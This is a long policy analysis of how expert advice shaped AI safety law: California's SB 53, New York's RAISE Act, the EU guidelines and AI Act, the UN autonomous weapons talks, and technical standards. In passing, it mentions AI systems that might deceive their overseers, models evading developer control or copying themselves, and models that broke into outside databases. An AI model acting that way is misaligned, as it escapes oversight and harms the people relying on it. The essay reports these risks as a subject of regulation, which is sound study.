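Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 ten weeks before the group's draft, on 7 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB53*. The bill at first dealt mainly with CalCompute and whistleblowers, and the Senate passed it 37–0. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener expanded it to make the largest companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations.

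A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amendments to incorporate more of the report. Six of them, with what became of each by September, were:

1. Developers must say which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. This survived.
2. Only companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue count as large developers. Legislators raised the figure to $500 million.
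3. Developers must disclose whether they can shut a model down. The committee's September summary no longer lists this duty.
4. Developers must tell the authorities about imminent threats within 24 hours. This survived.
5. The state must publish anonymous annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. This survived.
6. Developers must undergo annual independent audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed this.

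The second amendment shows why a legislature's account of its sources needs checking. The working group had warned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The committee reasonably wanted to spare start-ups, but it did not get the idea from the report.

On 5 September legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Companies would no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and would instead send the state confidential summaries.

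Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes each year. This was California's response to the working group's request for a way to keep thresholds up to date, but the department, like the working group, can only advise.

The duty to report incidents shrank too. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final version requires them to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result. But at least one change made the law broader. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered the threshold to more than 50.

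In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes to who can claim protection. The new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who saw a colleague falsify a safety test would have to rely on older laws.

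Both sides quoted the experts. Anthropic, an AI company, supported the bill and wrote that it put the experts' phrase "trust but verify" into practice. Three business groups that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further cited the working group's warning about company size and its advice to disclose security weaknesses carefully. Rietig saw the same behaviour in the climate talks.

Sceptics can also point out that legislators kept most of the disclosure that companies could accept and removed much of the outside checking, even though the group had written that transparency is often not enough without verification. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and Senator Scott Wiener agreed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2025) that it codified companies' voluntary commitments.

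The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records.

### What the group can take credit for

The most obvious candidates for provisions that came from the report were proposed before it was written. Whistleblower protection, the threshold of 10^26 operations and CalCompute, a public computing cluster, were all in SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described CalCompute in April 2024, five months before the working group existed, and public computing is not among the group's eight principles. SB 1047 also had safety protocols, incident reports and audits.

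Even without the group, California's legislature would probably have again considered requiring companies to publish safety protocols. When the group reported, legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills to require such protocols and annual audits, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged. By September, both houses of New York's legislature had passed that state's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also required incident reports.

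Some secondary provisions are better candidates, because they match the group's advice and do not appear in the committee's summary of SB 1047:

- Members of the public can report incidents to the same state office as developers. The committee traced this to the group's proposal to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting.
- Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. According to the committee, the group recommended this and New York's bill lacked it.
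- Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. To justify this, the committee quoted the group's warning that capable systems may learn to deceive their overseers.

These provisions reach the third step on the scale of evidence, the adoption of proposals. The case is strongest for public reporting, because the committee linked it to a specific recommendation. But the group was recommending a practice common in medicine and aviation, and legislators could have copied it directly from those fields.

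### Political cover

The report may have affected Governor Newsom's decision to sign the law more than it affected the law's text. Newsom had vetoed a bill on AI safety and then faced another from the same senator. Signing it would have looked inconsistent without a reason, and the report gave him one. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report" and pointed out that Newsom had asked for the report. The group's three leaders were more restrained, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

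There is little sign that the experts changed what Newsom wanted. In his veto message, he had already called for safety protocols and complained that SB 1047 covered only large, expensive models. Yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If that complaint had been his main reason for the veto, SB 53 should have troubled him at least as much. A simpler explanation is that SB 53 required far less of the industry. It doesn't ban risky releases or require developers to be able to shut a model down, and its penalties are much smaller.

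The evidence about AI had also changed. In its final report, the group wrote that signs of models helping novices with biological and other weapons had grown since its March draft. Newsom might have responded to this evidence even if nobody had compiled it for him, since much of it came from the companies' own publications.

Political cover can still help a bill become law. If Newsom would have vetoed any bill that lacked expert backing, the group is one of the reasons California had a law in 2025, even though it invented few of the provisions. The order of the drafts fits this explanation. Wiener had most of the ideas in 2024 but left the duties to publish and report out of SB 53 until the experts had finished. He also thanked the governor for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that the two offices negotiated the text. No public evidence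 shows what Newsom would have done without the report.

Experts in the ozone case made a treaty earlier and stricter. In California, they probably helped to bring forward a law that the state might have passed later, and gave its supporters a principled reason to accept a milder law that relied on disclosure rather than prohibition.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A large developer is now legally required to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer still writes the framework and has a reason to keep it vague.

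It is hard to tell how much the law has changed what companies do. Companies were publishing safety frameworks before the law applied, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is weak evidence of the law's effect. The law also exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, came out in November 2026. Singer was the lead author and Cuéllar contributed, so members of the original group were advising on a law that partly follows their earlier advice. Ten months after the law took effect, they were still discussing which companies such rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also wrote that California would need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

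The law's narrow definition of an incident gives some reason for that concern. *Trust but Verify* mentions models that broke into outside databases, and a developer might not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt.

Haas thought that experts gain lasting influence by taking posts in government. In one small example, Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* at Oxford, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. But others have moved to industry. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is at OpenAI.

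### New York and Illinois

In his signing statement, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). Two other states have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's final law contains some of SB 53's exact wording. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Both laws also use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 capped penalties at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Chip Dispatch's *New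 York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the law now caps them at $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours, the same limit as in SB 1047 and stricter than California's 15 days.

The working group deserves only a small share of the credit for New York's law. The bill was under way before the group reported, and much of what the two states' laws have in common, such as the computing threshold, comes from SB 1047. California's example seems to have made New York's law more like SB 53, partly by weakening its penalties.

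New York, however, has set up more offices to enforce its law. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the state's dedicated AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul said the state might also require a "kill switch", an idea that California gave up with SB 1047. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit in November. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

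### Attempts to override state laws

Congress could override these laws before anyone learns whether they work. Under the US constitution, federal law can pre-empt state law, which stops states from enforcing their own rules on the subject. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (2026). The ban would very probably have covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

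The same draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that it included twice-yearly audits of the leading companies, which is more than California requires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that an AI safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

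A Senate draft bill under negotiation in September 2026 went further. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Pre-emption would therefore not necessarily undo what the working group recommended. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a law that required disclosure and independent audits, national rules would be closer to the group's advice than California's are now. If Congress only suspended state laws, the recommendations' effect on law would have lasted a year or two. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

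### The reports due in January 2027

The first official reports under SB 53 are due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology will advise on whom the law should cover, and a consortium will present its plan for CalCompute if the legislature has funded the work.

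A count of zero incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that models caused no serious harm, that companies failed to report incidents, or that the definition left out most of what went wrong. A few reports of models deceiving their developers would be more informative, especially if the companies had not already disclosed those cases. Reports from the public would directly test one of the group's ideas. But the summaries will be anonymous, so nobody outside the state government will be able to compare companies.

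The working group warned that thresholds based on computing power might stop being a good guide to danger. If the department agrees and legislators change the law, the group's recommendation will have had an effect that is harder to attribute to SB 1047, although that bill also had a way to update its scope.

In early December 2026, without waiting for the figures, legislators introduced a set of AI safety bills for the session that starts on 4 January, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. One proposal would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). Fifteen months earlier, the legislature had dropped a much weaker audit requirement that would not have begun until 2030.

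## Does the need to agree weaken the message? The EU expert group and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

California's legislators weakened their experts' advice after receiving it. A group of experts can also weaken its own advice before anyone else reads it, because some members refuse to sign a stronger text. Outsiders seldom see this happen, but members of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI told journalists about their disputes, and diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons complained on the record about what they had lost.

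### How the EU group lost its red lines

Thomas Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, at first had the job of defining "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are.

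According to Metzinger and the consumer representative Ursula Pachl, the industry members, who held half the seats, pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, who declined to comment. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines of April 2019. Both accounts come from members who lost the argument, and Bergmann's part in drafting the list suggests that industry was not united.

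Some of the retreat happened before the public saw any text. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, released for consultation in December 2018, already used the milder heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" for the section on these subjects. According to a note, members had not agreed on how far the subjects raised concerns. The draft's recommendations were also fairly mild. For citizen scoring in limited areas of life, for example, it called for transparency and "ideally" a way to opt out.

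The final guidelines still include identification, covert AI, scoring and autonomous weapons as examples of concerns. The group also wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, so Metzinger slightly overstated his complaint that nothing non-negotiable remained. However, the guidelines contain no list of things that nobody should do.

The draft's discussion of long-term risks shrank for a different reason. The draft covered conscious AI, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and AI that improves itself without supervision. The group considered these unlikely but potentially very harmful, and suggested spending money to reduce the uncertainty about them. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. In the final version, the group moved the examples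 to a footnote and added that many members consider them unrealistic.

Despite that footnote, the subject entered EU law in 2024. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves and problems in keeping models under human control. Legislators wrote the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT had made such models famous, so events probably did more than the expert group to put these risks in the law.

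### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The draft had ten requirements for trustworthy AI and the final guidelines had seven, but the group mostly reorganized them. For instance, it merged robustness with safety and privacy with data governance. It also added societal and environmental well-being.

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act lists all seven of the expert group's requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". It says voluntary codes of conduct under the Act should be based on them, but companies, researchers and standards bodies need only take them into account "as appropriate".

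The Act's binding duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, cover many of the same topics. Articles 9 to 15 require providers to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records, tell deployers how the system works, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Only societal and environmental well-being has no clear counterpart among these duties.

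The overlap does not prove that the duties came from the group. Gornet (2025) concludes in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* that the group notably influenced the Act, but that the Act also builds on EU data protection law and product safety rules. Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters and found that some principles had spread throughout the field. The group took the five ethical principles in its draft from an earlier academic project, AI4People. The Commission could therefore have found a similar list without the group.

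The right to an explanation shows how hard it is to tell how much the group influenced the AI Act. The group wrote that people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives, and Article 86 of the Act gives people such a right for many high-risk systems. But the article applies to decisions that have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect a person, a phrase from the EU's 2016 data protection law, which is older than the group.

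### The red lines and the practices that Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices. The table compares how the Act and the draft treat long-term risk and the subjects of the deleted red lines.

| Subject | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Endangers freedom and autonomy, especially if public authorities do it on a large scale | Ban on scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
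| Identifying people by their faces | Strong concerns unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions; ban on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping |
| AI that hides what it is | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Duty to tell people, but no general ban |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a binding common position | Systems used only for military purposes fall outside the Act |
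| Long-term risks | Unlikely, but worth research | No ban; developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks |

Only scoring and facial identification became bans, and police may still use live identification to look for a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. Article 5 also bans practices not in Klöver and Fanta's account of the red lines, such as reading employees' emotions at work and predicting crime from a person's profile alone.

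Removing the red lines is unlikely to have delayed these bans, because in April 2019 the Commission had not yet proposed a law that could contain them. The group also returned to the subject in June 2019, when it recommended a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting the group's policy recommendations. A ban on scoring would have cost European companies little, which may be why a group with so many industry members could support it.

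The Commission did not follow that advice at first, and its White Paper of February 2020 proposed no list of banned practices. The bans appeared in the proposal of April 2021, after dozens of civil society organisations had campaigned for red lines. The proposed ban on scoring covered only its use by public authorities, which had been the main worry in the group's draft. This overlap suggests the draft may have influenced the proposal, but China's scoring schemes were well known and other critics had the same worry. Legislators later extended the ban to companies.

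The group therefore probably helped prepare the ban on scoring but had little to do with most of the other bans. Removing the red lines mainly hurt campaigners, who spent the next two years demanding bans but could not say that experts from Google and IBM had already agreed to them.

### The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems, so the autonomous weapons on Metzinger's list remained a matter for national governments and the UN. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold informal expert meetings on these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The formal Group of Governmental Experts, in which any state can block a text, first met in 2017.

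In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Among other things, they affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, that states should check whether new weapons are legal, and that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. None of the principles bans a weapon, and several restate duties that states already had.

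In 2023, states gave the group the more ambitious task of formulating "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate quoted in UN, 2025). The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported using it that way, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

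Support from 70 states was not enough. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) had criticised the talks as subject to a "minority rule". The women's peace organisation WILPF reports that at a session in March 2026 Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions.

### The last fifteen hours

The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. In a working paper announced by ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross also wanted to keep the draft's existing content, and recommended that any treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that opposition from the US and Russia had put an agreement in doubt.

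American and Russian diplomats then rewrote much of the text in the final 15 hours, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation. The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) gives the fullest summary in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The diplomats removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review AI-identified targets before an attack. They did this in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

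The *Post* relied on documents and three unnamed people, but diplomats' public statements the following week support the outline of its account. In the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement. The United States praised the result and said the group had needed more time on some issues, such as when states should review modified weapons.

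The *Post* found that a 2023 Pentagon directive, issued under President Biden, contained provisions similar to several of the deleted ones. President Trump ordered an update of that directive in June 2026. The change of government seems to explain the American position better than any lack of expert agreement.

The deletions also make the need for consensus look more damaging than it was. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was provisional, and nothing in it counted as agreed until everything was. The United States and Russia had therefore never agreed to the paragraphs they removed. Without the need for consensus, the other states could have kept those paragraphs, but they could not have made either country follow them.

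The agreed text kept some demanding parts. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what the weapon can do. The group considered descriptions based on purpose or main function but did not adopt them, so a government cannot exclude a weapon by saying it was designed for something else. The UN transcript of the last day shows that In den Bosch also put on record how to read an exception for a "specific group of targets". The exception may apply if soldiers choose a particular formation to attack. But if they choose a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which tanks to hit, it still counts as autonomous.

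### Whether the signatures were worth it

In den Bosch defended the compromise a week later. He accepted that every delegation felt it had made difficult concessions, but said this was "not a loss" because the group could now continue its work from a stronger position. South Africa and South Korea wanted to keep the talks under the convention because it includes the major military powers. The usual alternative is a treaty among willing states, such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A weaker text that these countries have accepted may restrain them more, because their opponents can cite it against them.

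Turkey showed how a state can accept a text and still limit what others can quote against it. Before the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate put conditions on record. Turkey would read every "must" as referring only to obligations it already had. It would not read references to control and human judgement as creating a new legal standard or requiring constant human control. It also repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. These conditions left the report's wording unchanged, but they would give Turkey an answer to anyone who accused it of breaking its commitments.

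Events in the autumn gave some support to the defence of compromise. In October, seven states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a treaty protocol, building on the September text (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower plan, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

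The November review conference weakened these plans too. JURIST reports that the new mandate asks the group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and leaves its legal form undecided until the drafting is done. After accepting the September text, Russia still argued that existing law was sufficient and the United States still preferred voluntary norms. The group has produced no binding rule in 13 years of talks. But its job is now to draft an instrument, where before it only had to list possible elements, and states that oppose a binding treaty left that possibility open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

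### Industry seats, vetoes and deadlines

If Metzinger and Pachl are right, the EU group dropped its red lines mainly because industry held seats on it. But industry seats do not explain what happened to the passage on long-term risks, because the two members who threatened to leave over it were academics. They also do not explain the deletions in Geneva, where the negotiators represented governments.

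The power to block a text is a better general explanation. Every state in the Geneva group had this power. Members of the EU group had no formal veto, but the guidelines would have looked less authoritative if well-known ethicists had resigned over them, so a threat to leave worked much like a veto for well-known members. It worked less well for Metzinger, who publicly criticised the guidelines but could not restore the red lines.

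A deadline gives a bargaining advantage to the states that mind failure least. In den Bosch opened the last session by telling delegates that their time had "effectively run its course" (UN, 2026). States that wanted a treaty risked losing three years of work if the week ended without a report. Russia, which saw no need for new restrictions, had less to lose. The deadline also favoured countries with enough lawyers to rewrite paragraphs overnight. It probably did not cause the American and Russian objections, though, since both countries could have blocked the same paragraphs at a later session.

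In both groups, the need to agree weakened rules more than descriptions. The EU group dropped its prohibitions but kept its principles. The Geneva group kept a fairly strict description of autonomous weapons, without the requirement that a person review their targets. Maas and colleagues' view of consensus would predict this pattern.

The EU group could have avoided some of the damage by publishing the red lines and naming the members who rejected them, much as the first AI safety report let advisers record their dissent. Naming dissenters would have helped less in the UN talks, where the states most likely to dissent were those whose weapons the rules were meant to restrain.

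## How voluntary technical standards acquire legal force

The expert groups in Brussels and Geneva had to hope that somebody would later put their words into law. Standards committees can influence the law more reliably, because legislators sometimes agree to give a technical text legal consequences before it is finished. Following the text remains voluntary, but a company that does so may find it easier to prove that it obeyed the law, or may avoid a penalty. The EU's AI Act works like this through harmonised standards and a code of practice, and legislators in Colorado and Texas have used a framework from the US standards institute, NIST, in a similar way.

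### From a request to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU legislators have written general safety requirements for many products and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act extends this method to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

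1. The Commission asks for standards. It sent its first request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, and amended it in 2025.
2. A joint committee of the two, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who can explain the law and comment on drafts but cannot vote or write the text.
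3. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. Its checklist asks, for example, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
5. If it is satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators take them to meet the legal requirements it covers.
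6. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

A standard has no legal effect until the European Commission publishes a reference to it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the standard then forms part of EU law, and in 2024 the court ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of such standards.

A company may comply without following the standard, but it must then show for itself that its method is good enough. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own products instead of hiring an outside assessor, and the standard will probably determine what they check.

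JTC 21's first standard for the AI Act covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for meeting the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first of a broader suite. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The other standards were still under development that month, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliamentary Research Service has since updated.

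### How "acceptable" risk becomes a company's own threshold

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and make sure that the remaining risk is "acceptable". Legislators did not define how much risk is acceptable and left that to the committee.

JTC 21's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), went out for comment in May 2026. It defines risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. A provider would first write down its criteria for acceptable risk. It would then look for hazards in the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimate the risks and compare them with its criteria. If a risk was too high, the provider would add controls, check that they worked, and evaluate the remaining risk, individually and overall. It would document all this and keep collecting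 information after the system went on sale.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and finds that it marks people down for gaps in their careers. This could disadvantage people who have been ill or raised children. The company might decide that applicants with gaps must reach the interview stage at at least 90 percent of the rate of equally qualified applicants without them. If a test gives 80 percent, the company has to change the software and test it again, and if the new result is 92 percent, it can record that and make no further changes.

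A competitor might set its threshold at 75 percent and sell the software unchanged. Both companies could conform to the draft, which requires objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must take account of the state of the art, and this requirement might rule out a very lax threshold. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements.

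The committee had good reason not to pick a number, since no single threshold would suit both a recruitment tool and a medical device. But legislators left the meaning of "acceptable" to the committee, which has so far left much of it to the companies. A regulator could still challenge the 75 percent threshold, though it would have to overcome the presumption that the competitor had complied. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group behind *Bias baked in*, that standards tend to deal with process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

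The draft may change before the Commission assesses it, but its definition of an AI system probably won't. JTC 21 copied that definition almost word for word from the AI Act, so the OECD's phrases in it have reached engineers as well as legislators.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

JTC 21 might have saved time by adopting an existing international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to use it for quality management. A Microsoft employee was the editor of both the international text and the corresponding European one.

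Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations and the AI Act with products. Risk also means different things in the two texts. In the standard, it means risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against lost profit. The European Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. JTC 21 then went through it line by line and kept what fitted. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

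An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, with assigned responsibilities, records and reviews, but not that a particular model is accurate, fair or hard to misuse. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) separates controls, such as documented oversight, from tests of how a system behaves. It cites ISO/IEC 42001 for a check that a company has defined who oversees its AI, but uses other sources for stress tests and attacks on the system. A certified company could still release a dangerous model, although its records might make it easier to find out why.

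### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

A safe harbour protects people who follow a named practice from some liability. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance, organised around the functions govern, map, measure and manage. Buscemi and colleagues describe it as high-level and not aligned with the legal duties the EU imposes. State legislators still found it useful because it gave them a respected account of good practice that they did not have to write.

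Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans, referred to the NIST framework twice. It required companies using these systems to have a reasonable risk management programme, and listed the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards for judging what was reasonable. It also offered a defence to a company that otherwise complied with one of those texts or an equivalent, but only if the company had found the violation through feedback, testing or internal review and cured it.

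In August 2025, legislators moved the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026. The protection written in 2024 could also change, so anyone hoping to use it would need to check the current text.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. If it discovers the violation through outside feedback or adversarial testing, it doesn't need to have followed a framework. The Attorney General must also give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing. These other protections limit the framework's legal effect. California's SB 53 gives no comparable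 protection and only requires large developers to explain how they use recognised standards.

Courts would have to decide what substantial compliance with the framework means, because NIST did not write it as a pass-or-fail test. A judge might find it hard to distinguish a careful company that kept records of how it applied each part from a careless one, which could produce similar paperwork.

Both legislatures also referred to the latest version of NIST's guidance. This keeps the law current but lets a federal agency change the terms of a state's safe harbour without a vote in that state. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Such a revision could alter what counts as good practice under a Colorado law written to prevent discrimination. In the EU,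 by contrast, the Commission must approve each standard before it has legal effect.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 without any harmonised standards for them. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission had still not requested any by October 2026. To fill the gap, the Act provides for a code of practice that companies can rely on to show that they comply, but only a harmonised standard gives them the presumption of conformity.

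The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair the drafting of the code, among them Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The office received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

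Developers who sign that chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. All four also appear in the safety reports that Bengio led. Those reports may have directly influenced the chapter, since Bengio chaired both efforts, but several companies already tested for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities under their own policies.

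Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Signing the code changes how a company shows that it meets its duties under the Act, but not which duties it has. The Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories kept to the code, and it may also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission's guidelines suggest that these companies compare their own measures with those in the code, so Meta could not easily keep the code from becoming the standard of comparison by declining to sign.

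Critics disagree about whom the process favoured. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the final code left it out of the four that signatories must always assess. The omission suited the companies, but it also matched the priorities of researchers who worry most about catastrophes, so comparing the drafts does not show who was responsible. Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that companies did not get everything they wanted.

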